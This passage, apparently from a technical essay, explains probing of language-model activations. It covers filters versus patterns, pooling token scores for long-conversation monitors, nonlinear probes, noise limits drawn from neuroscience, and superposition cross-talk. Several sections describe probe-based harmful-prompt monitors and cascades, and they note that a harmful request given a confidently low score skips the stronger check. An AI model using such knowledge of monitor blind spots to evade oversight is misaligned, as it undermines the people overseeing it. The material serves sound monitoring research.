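In the two-unit example, the second unit has a weight of −0.8 and no relation to cats. So a large weight doesn't show that a unit represents the property, and a negative weight doesn't show that the property makes the unit less active. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers against reading weights this way. In one of their examples, one channel records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to remove the heartbeat, with weights of equal size. In another example, the channel without the brain signal gets twice the weight of the channel with it. A surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave the tissue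 that needed removing.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal, from a *pattern*, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single linear readout, the pattern is proportional to

a = Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix over all the examples, with both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one unit and the probe's output. For the second unit in the example this is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the pattern points along (1, 0) and correctly leaves that unit out. The filter and the pattern point the same way if the units are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is unlikely in a language model.

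Filters and patterns differ greatly in practice. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared filters, patterns and differences of means for 150 probes, using the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The pattern was almost identical to the difference of means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between filter and pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The filters also depended more on which questions were in the training set. Between the two least similar of a probe's five versions, the median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for filters and 0.99 for patterns.

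Researchers still often read weights as if they were patterns. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that probe directions approximate the difference between class means, which holds only if the noise is simple enough. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) projects probe weights into the model's vocabulary to see which tokens they favour. The tokens made no sense, and the researchers concluded that the probes probably don't use directions that people can easily interpret. That may be right, but weights that partly cancel noise would give the same result. Projecting the patterns would have been a fairer test.

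A probe can be accurate without showing what its direction means. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), several probes on a maze-solving network were 78% to 85% accurate, but their directions changed from one random seed to another.

The difference of means also has a weakness, which is that it can pick up something other than the intended property. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts that researchers had modified in six ways, each meant to bring out a different property. The six mean differences all pointed in roughly the same direction, apparently because they mostly reflected the presence of a modification. The trained probes had nearly perpendicular weights, with an average cosine of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B. The researchers take this as evidence of six separate properties, but it is weaker evidence than it looks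 because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

Leask and Al Moubayed interpret a probe differently, by rewriting its direction as a weighted sum of activations from actual inputs. The formula for w above already has this form, but it uses every training example. Their method needs as few as 10 activations and keeps the probe's performance on its task, so a person can look at the 10 inputs behind a direction instead of 4,096 weights. They also report that these probes are unaffected by affine transformations of the activation space, such as rotating, stretching or shifting it. This helps when an old probe stops working after fine-tuning. They found that in some cases part of the failure came from such a transformation, so the model's representations had changed less than the failure suggested.

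### One score from many tokens

A probe that reads one position per text needs no further steps. A monitor for long conversations computes a score sⱼ = w·hⱼ at every token j and has to combine these scores into one. The table compares several ways to do this on invented scores. In the first text, two neighbouring tokens score 3 and the other six score −1. In the second, one token scores 4 and the other seven score −1. The third is the first text followed by 92 more tokens that score −1.

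| Rule | Two-token passage | One-token spike | Passage in a long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Mean | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest mean of two neighbours | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Highest moving average | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Softmax weighting | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.1 |

Using the last token's score works only if the model has already gathered the relevant information there. The mean uses every token, but a short harmful passage may barely change it in a long, otherwise harmless text. The maximum avoids this problem but is sensitive to a single stray score. It also tends to rise with the length of the text. If harmless tokens have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 scores averages about 2.5, and the highest of 10,000 averages about 3.9.

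A rolling mean is the average score in a short window that slides along the text. The probe keeps the highest average, so one stray token matters less. McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. The moving average in the table does something similar without storing a window. At each token, it adds half of the new score to half of the previous average. Softmax weighting averages all the scores, with each weighted by e^(sⱼ/φ), so high scores count more. The table uses φ = 1, and larger values of φ bring the result closer to the plain mean.

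An *attention probe* learns separately which tokens to look at and what to conclude from them. It has two directions, q and v, and computes

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = e^(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ e^(q·hₖ)

If q is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the mean. If q and v are the same, the probe uses softmax weighting with φ = 1. Letting q and v differ can also cause errors. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, v gave a high score to the word "jammer", but q put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

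The results don't point to one best rule. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences between them, and the last token did consistently badly. When the research group EleutherAI compared probes on two collections of datasets, the mean usually beat the last token on one collection but usually lost to it on the other. Which of the two does better probably depends on whether the evidence is spread through the text or collected at the end.

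EleutherAI also found that an attention probe with eight pairs of q and v, called heads, did better than the mean on most datasets in the first collection, while a single head had mixed results. Part of the eight-head probe's apparent advantage came from the choice of optimiser. It beat mean probes every time when both used the same optimiser, but not every time when the mean probes used one that suited them better.

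Kramár and colleagues found that softmax weighting in attention probes caused too many false alarms on long texts. Their MultiMax probe instead takes the highest token score for each head and adds these scores together. It generalised better to long texts than earlier designs such as the averaged probe. They also combined attention with rolling means over 10-token windows.

Computation is little reason to prefer one rule over another. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that on Llama-3.3-70B, a mean probe takes 8,192 operations per token and an attention probe takes 16,384, while the model itself takes about 140 billion. An attention probe also doesn't have to start again at each new token, because it can update the sums in its numerator and denominator as the text grows. The amount of training data is a better reason to prefer one rule, since the mean probe did best in McKenzie and colleagues'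 tests when there were few training examples.

### Curved boundaries and hard cases

Some properties can't be read with a weighted sum. In the earlier two-unit example, "a cat in the present or a dog in the past" is such a property. The cat reading is 2 or 0 and the tense reading is 2 or −2, so the four sentences form a rectangle, with the two that have the property at opposite corners. No straight line separates those two from the others. But multiplying the tense reading by the cat reading minus 1 gives 2 for both sentences that have the property and −2 for both that don't.

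A nonlinear probe can learn products like this. The usual choice is a small neural network (an MLP). Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, instead add terms to a linear probe:

s = b + w·h + Σᵣ λᵣ (uᵣ·h)² + …

and continue up to the fifth power. A separate weight for each pair of 4,096 units would take 16.8 million numbers. Using 64 learned directions uᵣ reduces this to about 262,000. They train one power at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so stopping after the first term gives the original linear probe.

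They tested the probes on detecting harmful prompts, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. These are the test results, in percent:

| Probe | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Pairs of units only | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
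| Fifth power | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

For each model, the best and worst probes differ by at most 1.6 points. The same probes scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on held-out prompts from the training set. Changing the prompts affected scores here far more than changing the probe's formula, so better training data would probably have helped more than a more complicated formula.

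Nonlinear probes have other drawbacks. Oldfield and colleagues expect theirs to need stronger regularisation when examples are scarce. Kramár and colleagues found that nonlinear probes in particular vary a lot with their random starting values, so the researchers train many and keep the ones that do best on validation data. The LessWrong post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that a nonlinear probe's success is also weaker evidence about the model, because a more flexible probe may be computing more of the answer itself.

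The polynomial shows exactly which pairs of units raised a score, but this information is hard to use. A request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb scored 18.11 in total, and the pairs that Oldfield and colleagues identify as raising the score added only 0.005 each.

Most inputs are easy to classify, so a monitor can save the longer calculation for the rest. Oldfield and colleagues' probe computes the linear term first and stops if the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Otherwise, it adds the next higher-order term and checks again. On Gemma-3-27B, this often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

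Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts that score above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies those in between. McKenzie and colleagues send the cases closest to the median score to a language model, then average its output with the probe's. They use the median because their probe's probabilities are not accurate enough for 0.5 to mark the point of greatest uncertainty.

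All of these schemes rely on the first probe to identify hard cases. If it gives a harmful request a confidently low score, the request never reaches the more compute-intensive check.

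## How many units must be read together, and when do more stop helping?

The probe on layer 12 of the example model reads 4,096 units but might not need them all. One unit's reading would be easier to interpret, and a probe with only a few weights can learn from fewer examples. The number of units needed depends on how the network distributes a property among its units and on how much of their noise the units share. Interpretability researchers have studied the distribution by limiting how many units a probe may use. Most of the theory of shared noise comes from neuroscience, where researchers can usually record only part of a brain area and have to estimate what the other neurons would add.

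### One unit, a few, or a whole layer

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes that could use at most k neurons, with k from 1 to 256. They tested more than 100 properties, such as the language of a text, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation. The seven Pythia models they studied had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They read MLP neurons, which are more likely to be meaningful individually.

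Finding the best k neurons is hard because there are many possible combinations. A layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 11 billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best group of k among those neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and retrained until only k were left.

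Some properties of whole texts seemed to be represented by a single neuron each. The researchers found neurons that were active almost only in French text, in US patent documents or in code written in the language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to it only in Go. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's average prediction error on French text by 8%. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with the smallest model's 12,000, removing one neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. Other neurons in the largest model could apparently do much of the same work.

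For two-word phrases, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to a phrase such as "social security" but not to "social" or "security" in other phrases. They found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly for each of the 21 phrases they tested. On a much larger collection of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than to the original phrase.

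Adding the activations of three neurons can isolate a phrase that none of them isolates alone. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 1 on "social security" and 2 on some unrelated phrases of its own. No threshold on a single neuron can pick out "social security". But if no other phrase activates more than one of the three, the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for everything else. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the sum of three real neurons separated "social security" from nearly every other combination of tokens in the data. This works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at a given position, so activations from different unrelated phrases can't add together.

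A high score for one neuron can be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The others were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score. Looking at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly doesn't reliably reveal what else activates it. For one neuron that responded to many different phrases, 16 of the top 20 examples in 10 billion tokens were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

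A property that needs several neurons is also hard to interpret, because the probe's scores alone don't show whether each neuron is a clear signal or an ambiguous one. A probe for living female footballers might do badly with one neuron and well with three because the model has separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". "Social security", by contrast, is spread over three ambiguous neurons.

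Larger models used fewer neurons for some properties but not for others. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while those of parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little. For some very simple properties, the smallest models had the most concentrated representations. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

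Their method probably underestimates how much a whole layer can add. Its first step keeps only neurons with a large difference in means, so it would discard a neuron like the second unit in the earlier two-unit example, which carried no signal but cancelled noise. Sparse probing is good at finding where a property is visible, but for the most accurate reading it makes more sense to start from the whole layer and use regularisation. With enough training examples, a probe on all the units can't do worse than one on some of them, because it can give the rest a weight of zero. How much better it can do depends on the noise.

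### Why averaging reaches a floor

Suppose N units respond to a property in exactly the same way. Each has a noise variance of σ², and each pair has a noise correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If the noise is independent, ρ is 0 and the variance of the average is σ²/N, so adding units can make it as small as we like. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 0.19 for ten units, 0.109 for a hundred and 0.1009 for a thousand. It never falls below 0.1, which is the variance from averaging just ten independent units.

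*Correlations and Neuronal Population Information* (Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2016) describes how neuroscientists met this problem. In a 1994 experiment, Zohary and colleagues investigated why monkeys judging visual motion did little better than the most sensitive single neuron recorded. If the neurons' noise were independent, the brain could do far better by averaging many of them. They found that neurons with similar responses shared some of their noise, which limits the benefit of averaging. Average noise correlations in the brain are typically between 0.01 and 0.2, according to Kohn and colleagues, so 0.1 is a realistic value.

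### Why varied units can avoid it

The floor depends on every unit responding in the same way. Suppose the property raises the activation of half the units by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, with the same noise correlation, ρ = 0.1, between every pair. Subtracting the second half's total from the first's adds the signals together and cancels the noise that moves all the units together. Dividing the difference by N, as before, gives a reading with variance (1 − ρ)/N. This approaches zero as N grows and is slightly lower than the variance with independent noise.

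The units don't need opposite responses. In the fourth column of this table, half the units respond with a strength of 1.5 and half with 0.5, so their average response equals that of the identical units. The values are the sensitivity d′ of the best weighted sum.

| Units | Independent noise, identical units | ρ = 0.1, identical units | ρ = 0.1, strengths 1.5 and 0.5 | ρ = 0.1, half up and half down |
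|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.1 | 17.0 | 33.3 |

When units carry the signal at different strengths, the best readout gives positive weights to the strong units and negative weights to the weak ones. This loses a little signal but removes most of the shared noise. A plain average of the same units would keep that noise, so adding more units would eventually stop helping.

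Kohn and colleagues explain this with neurons that each respond most strongly to a different stimulus, such as a line at a particular angle. If we arrange the neurons by that angle, their responses form a hill whose position indicates the angle of the line being shown. Noise that affects all neurons equally raises or lowers the hill without moving it sideways, so the best readout can ignore it. Noise shared by neurons with similar preferred angles distorts the hill and can make it seem to have moved. This second kind of noise imposes a limit when all the neurons have tuning of the same shape, but more varied tuning can remove that limit.

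The average noise correlation doesn't show how good a reading can be. The 2021 review *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* lists studies of the retina and cortex in which the pattern of noise correlations improved the reading.

### Linear Fisher information

Neuroscientists measure how well the best linear readout could do with *linear Fisher information*:

I = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′

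Here f′ lists how much each unit's mean response changes when the stimulus changes by one step, such as one degree, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The best unbiased linear estimate of the stimulus has a variance of 1/I. If a readout only has to separate two classes, f′ becomes the difference between the class means, Δμ, and I becomes the square of the best d′. In the earlier two-unit example, the best d′ is 1.67 and I is 2.78.

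Fisher information is more useful than accuracy for telling whether extra units still help. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it levels off even when every new unit adds as much information as the last. In the table above, a hundred identical units with correlated noise would be 93% accurate and a hundred with mixed strengths would be 99.9% accurate, but the second group has four times as much information. If two groups of units have independent noise, their Fisher information adds up, so a curve of information against number of units that bends downwards is a sign of redundancy.

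### The noise that no linear readout can remove

Suppose a researcher shows a picture of a line at 45°, but the picture shakes slightly, so the line is sometimes at 46°. Every neuron then responds as it would to a line at 46°. The researcher can't distinguish this noise from a real change of angle by reading any combination of neurons, because both have the same effect on every neuron.

Let ε be the variance of the shaking and Σ₀ the covariance of all the other noise. The total is

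Σ = Σ₀ + εf′f′ᵀ

Without the shaking, the information would be I₀ = f′ᵀΣ₀⁻¹f′. To find the effect of the shaking, multiply Σ by Σ₀⁻¹f′. The result is (1 + εI₀)f′, so Σ⁻¹f′ must equal Σ₀⁻¹f′ divided by 1 + εI₀. The information is therefore

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

Moreno-Bote and colleagues derived this bound and named this kind of noise *differential correlations*. The bound can also be written as 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, meaning that the variance of the best estimate is the variance from all other noise plus ε. Even if extra units make I₀ enormous, I never exceeds 1/ε. The derivation also shows that this noise leaves the direction of the best weights unchanged, so a readout can't adapt to it.

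The floor for identical units is a special case in which the shared noise moves all the units equally, as the signal does. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, ε is 0.1, so the information can't exceed 10 and d′ can't exceed 3.16.

A small ε is hard to detect in a recording of few units. If each unit adds 0.1 to I₀ and ε is 0.01, a hundred units give an information of 9.1, close to the 10 they would give without a limit. A thousand units give 50, ten thousand give 91, and reaching 95% of the maximum takes 19,000.

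We should expect some noise of this kind in a brain. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, point out that neurons in the cortex get their input from a smaller population of neurons and must inherit its noise along with its signal. It isn't clear whether the resulting limit is low enough to matter for the number of neurons an area actually contains.

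### Looking for the limit in mouse visual cortex

Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, looked for a limit in the primary visual cortex of awake mice. They showed the mice faint stripes moving in eight directions, hundreds of times per direction, and used a microscope to record neurons that glow when active. In 16 sessions with four mice, they recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once. They included the third of neurons with no clear preference for any direction, since these can still help cancel noise.

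The researchers computed the linear Fisher information for telling two directions apart, using random groups of neurons of different sizes. Each added neuron contributed less than the one before. They then shuffled each neuron's trials separately among repeats of the same stimulus, which removes noise correlations but leaves each neuron's own responses intact. After shuffling, the information grew linearly with the number of neurons and was higher for the full group in every dataset. Noise correlations had therefore reduced the information in the original recordings.

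To estimate the maximum, they assumed that I₀ grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The bound then becomes

1/I = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞

where c is the information that each neuron adds to I₀ and I∞ is the maximum. A plot of 1/I against 1/N should be a straight line, and the point where it meets the vertical axis gives 1/I∞. The fit was almost perfect, and the line met the axis clearly above zero, so the estimated maximum was finite. Kafashan and colleagues concluded that it would take tens of thousands of neurons to get 95% of the information, in an area that contains hundreds of thousands.

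In their recordings, 30% of the neurons, chosen to distinguish one pair of directions, held about 90% of the whole group's information about that pair but only about 55% about the next pair. Neurons chosen to do well on all pairs were no better than random ones. A small group can therefore look sufficient because the researcher chose it for one narrow question.

The weak point is that the estimate of tens of thousands is extrapolated from recordings of about 330 neurons, a range in which curves with and without a limit look similar. In one session, the standard score for comparing the two models, where lower is better, was −531.6 with a limit and −529.3 without one. The model with a limit scored better in nearly all comparisons, but these covered only the recorded range.

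*High precision coding in visual cortex* (Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings of up to 50,000 neurons at once. The best readout could detect a difference of 0.35° in the angle of a pattern, almost a hundred times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests. The researchers concluded that the animals' perception is limited by how later stages read the visual cortex, not by noise within it. In an article by Janelia, their research institute, senior author Marius Pachitariu suggests that other studies may have reached different conclusions because they recorded fewer neurons.

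That can't be the whole explanation. In one of Kafashan and colleagues' sessions, the smallest detectable difference was about 15°. If information grew in strict proportion to the number of neurons, going from 330 to 50,000 would reduce this to about 1.2°, still more than three times the 0.35° figure. Differences in the stimuli and methods must account for some of the gap. Very high precision also doesn't rule out a limit on information, which could be higher than anyone had thought.

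Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings from the same laboratory as the 0.35° result, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from each of five mice. Their approach splits the noise into perpendicular directions in activation space. If λᵢ is the noise variance along direction i and θᵢ is the angle between that direction and the signal f′, then

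I = Σᵢ |f′|² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ

As researchers add neurons at random, the squared signal |f′|² grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N. Noise variance along the noisiest directions can grow at the same rate, in which case the information from each of those directions stays constant. But total noise variance also grows only in proportion to N, so the variance along most directions has to grow more slowly. Those directions keep adding information if enough of the signal lies along them. Information therefore levels off only if the signal's share in them shrinks fast enough as N grows, which researchers can't determine by measuring only the noisiest directions.

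In the mouse data, the signal lay mostly along the noisier directions, with cos²θᵢ roughly proportional to λᵢ raised to a power γ. According to the theory, information grows in proportion to N if γ is 1 and reaches a limit if γ is 2. The boundary between growth and a limit depends on how quickly the noise variances fall from the largest to the smallest. For one mouse, the boundary was 1.86 and the measured γ was 1.42. γ was also below the boundary for the other mice, including after a correction for the limited number of trials.

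The theory predicts that information in that mouse grows roughly with the square root of the number of neurons and never reaches a maximum. Doubling the number of neurons would then raise the information by about 43% and d′ by about 20%.

Moosavi and colleagues argue that a good fit to the formula with a limit can't prove that the limit exists, because I₀ may grow in some other way outside the recorded range. They also tested an earlier study's method, which keeps only a few dimensions of the activity, on simulated data with no limit, and the method wrongly indicated one. Both criticisms seem right, but their own conclusion is also an extrapolation, because they estimated γ from groups of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons and assumed that the pattern continues indefinitely. Information also can't grow without limit in a real brain, since the eye supplies only so much, and they say that their theory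 leaves this out.

The studies agree that shared noise makes each additional neuron less useful. They disagree about neurons that nobody has recorded.

### What noise means when the weights are fixed

A mouse's neurons respond differently each time it sees the same picture. A language model with fixed weights produces the same activations each time it processes the same text, apart from rounding, so its noise is the variation between texts that share a label, such as differences in tense among the cat sentences.

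Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, make the same distinction for brains. They separate internal noise, which remains when everything about the stimulus is fixed, from the effects of *nuisance variables*, which are stimulus properties that don't matter for the task. They call the resulting correlations between neurons *nuisance correlations*. In a language model, nearly all noise correlations are of this kind.

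The formulas for averaging, Fisher information and its upper bound still apply, because they use only means and covariances, whatever the source of the variation. But the researcher now partly decides what counts as noise by choosing the texts. If every text is in the present tense, tense adds no noise to a cat probe. Adding texts in the past tense changes Σ, which changes the information and perhaps the best weights, even though the network is the same. Any measurement of how information grows with the number of units therefore depends on both the network and the texts.

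Noise that looks like the signal can also come from the labels. Suppose the label "about a cat" covers both a story about a cat and a report that mentions one in passing. The activations may then vary along the cat direction within the class. If the standard deviation of this variation is half the distance between the class means in both classes, ε is 0.25. Then d′ can't exceed 2 however many units the probe reads, and accuracy can't exceed 84% if the readings are normally distributed. More precise labels could raise this limit.

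A limit on linear information also need not limit the total information. Yang and colleagues describe a model neuron that responds to the edge of an object and whose response changes sign when black and white are swapped. If both versions are equally common, the average response is the same for every angle of the edge, so the linear Fisher information is zero. Squaring the response recovers the information. A nonlinear probe might likewise keep improving as units are added after a linear one has stopped.

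The mouse results don't show where, or whether, information levels off in a language model. There is no reason to expect the same straight-line fit or value of γ in a trained transformer. But the experiment would be easier to run there than in mice. A researcher could record every MLP neuron in a layer on labelled texts, so she wouldn't have to guess about unrecorded ones. She could then compute I for random groups of neurons of increasing size, and repeat the calculation after shuffling each neuron's values among texts with the same label. The main difficulty would be collecting enough texts to estimate Σ.

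The number of units means less in the residual stream, because rotating the whole space doesn't change the model's behaviour. A rotation could align the probe's direction with the first coordinate, and that single unit would then give the same reading as all 4,096 did before. The information in the whole layer stays the same under any rotation, so it is a better basis for comparison than the number of coordinates a probe needs.

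The mouse studies also give a reason to be careful about compressing activations before training a probe. Principal component analysis, a common method, keeps the directions in which activations vary most. Kafashan and colleagues found that the few directions containing most of the shared noise did not contain a comparable share of the information. If the same is true of a language model, compression could discard low-variance directions that a probe needs. Comparing probes trained with and without compression would help check for this.

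Reading several layers at once is another way to add units. In the residual stream, the extra units are far from independent, because the vector after layer 13 is the vector after layer 12 plus whatever layer 13 added. A probe that reads both can subtract one from the other to isolate what layer 13 added, which may be less noisy than either vector. A probe on several layers could also detect a property that is easy to read in early layers but hard to read in later ones, such as the difference between tests and real use in Nemotron3-49B. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probes on one layer miss properties that a model builds up over several layers. However, each extra layer adds 4,096 weights that the probe must learn from the same number of labelled texts.

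## How much do a network's other features interfere with a reading?

Most of the noise in a cat probe's score comes from the other things the text is about. A probe could avoid this noise if every feature's direction were at right angles to all the others. But the example model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so it has room for only 4,096 such directions, and the model probably represents far more features. If so, some directions must overlap (the superposition mentioned earlier), and each active feature adds a little to the readings of others.

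### Why features share dimensions

Researchers call one feature's unwanted contribution to another's reading *interference* or cross-talk. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks, including one trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

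Features that are rarely active can share dimensions because they seldom interfere with each other. A high-dimensional space can also hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular, and the number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

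A unit can respond to several features without superposition. In the earlier table of cat and dog sentences, both units responded to the animal and to the tense, but the two directions were at right angles, so neither reading affected the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also describes networks in which one neuron came to respond to several features because of random starting values, even though there was enough room to separate them.

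### Signal, cross-talk and residual

Suppose a layer represents m features. Feature j has a direction aⱼ of length 1 and a strength fⱼ, which is zero when the feature is inactive. If the features simply add up, the activation vector is

h = Σⱼ fⱼaⱼ + ξ

where ξ is whatever the sum leaves out. A linear probe for feature i with weights v then reads

v·h = fᵢ(v·aᵢ) + Σ fⱼ(v·aⱼ) + v·ξ

where the sum runs over all the features except i.

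The first term, the signal, is the feature's strength multiplied by how far the probe points in the feature's direction, and we can scale v to make that factor 1. The second term, the cross-talk, is the sum of every other active feature's strength times its overlap with the probe. These contributions can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. The last term, the residual, contains rounding errors, any curved structures that single directions can't describe, and any features missing from the list.

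Cross-talk depends on the overlap between the probe and the other features' directions, so a probe can avoid it even when the features themselves overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" points along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe along the "cat" direction picks up 0.6 of any happiness in the text. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) still gives 1 for "cat" but 0 for "happy", though its weight vector is longer, so it amplifies the residual by a quarter. Linear discriminant analysis cancels noise in this way, which can remove all cross-talk only if there are no more features than dimensions.

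### The size of the cross-talk

We can estimate the cross-talk in a crowded layer by assuming that the feature directions are random unit vectors and that each feature's probe points along that feature's own direction. If we rotate the space so that the probe lies along the first axis, its overlap with another feature is that feature's first coordinate. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the overlap averages zero and has a variance of 1/d.

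If k other features are active with strength 1 and their overlaps are independent, the variances add up:

variance of the cross-talk = k/d

In the example model, d is 4,096. With 51 active features, the variance is 51/4,096 = 0.0125, so the standard deviation is 0.11. An active feature has a signal of 1, so d′ is about 9. With a threshold of 0.5, an inactive feature's reading has to be 4.5 standard deviations above its mean for the feature to appear active, which happens about once in 270,000 readings.

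A researcher can therefore read one named feature reliably, but reading every feature in a large collection is harder. If the model has a million inactive features and she reads them all, about four will appear active by chance. Her list for that activation vector would include those four along with the 51 features that are actually active.

| Active features | Standard deviation of cross-talk | Chance that one inactive feature appears active | False readings among a million |
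|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 1 in 13 billion | almost none |
| 51 | 0.11 | 1 in 270,000 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1 in 1,500 | 690 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1 in 85 | 12,000 |

With 200 active features, a probe for one named feature would still be right almost 99% of the time, but nearly all the features that appeared active would be false positives.

Raising the threshold to 0.6 would cut the false readings for 51 active features from four to about 0.04, and it would hardly ever miss an active feature. This works only because every active feature has a strength of exactly 1. The reading for a feature with a strength of 0.5 would fall below the new threshold more than four times in five. More generally, Vompa (2026) states in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that a threshold can separate active from inactive features only if every inactive feature has a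 lower reading than every active one.

Placing the directions more carefully would hardly help. Shi and colleagues give a classical result, the Welch bound, from which it follows that the squared overlap between m directions in d dimensions averages at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this is only 0.4% below the 1/d of random directions. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) used the same quantity to predict how small trained networks behave. They multiplied it by the number of active features and by their average squared strength, so strong features add more cross-talk than weak ones. For networks with 10,000 possible features and an average of 50 active at once, this predicted both the reconstruction error and the number of features the networks represented. Narrow networks did not learn to represent some features, so a probe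 could not read those features even if interference were low.

The cross-talk is much larger than the effect of rounding. The sum of 51 nearly perpendicular directions has a length of about √51, or 7.1. In Khatri's experiments, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved activations by about 1% of their length, which would be 0.07 here. Spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, that comes to 0.07/√4,096, or about 0.001 along any one direction. The variances of independent errors add, so rounding would leave the total standard deviation at 0.11.

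The same reading can score well or badly depending on the measure used. In the example with 51 active features, a typical feature is active in only 51 of every million activation vectors, but cross-talk is present in all of them. The best linear estimate of the feature's strength therefore explains only 0.4% of its variance, even though d′ is about 9. Setting readings below 0.5 to 0 and those above 0.5 to 1 raises the figure to about 93%. A poor linear reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

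### Three features in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. Three features point from the centre of a circle at 120° to each other, so any two have an overlap of −0.5. Feature strengths can't be negative. The table gives the readings along the three directions when every active feature has a strength of 1.

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
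|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is active, replacing negative readings with zero gives exactly the right answer, whatever the feature's strength. With two active features, the same rule identifies the right ones but halves their strengths. A decoder that uses the fact that at most two features are active can recover the strengths exactly, because only one set of non-negative strengths with at most two above zero reproduces the activation vector.

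In the last case, the three arrows cancel, so the activation vector is the same as when no feature is active. A more complicated readout can remove cross-talk, but no decoder can tell these two states apart.

### Why the capacity results don't conflict

In some published estimates, the number of dimensions a layer needs grows with the square of k, the number of features active at once, while in others it grows in proportion to k. The estimates differ because they are answers to different questions.

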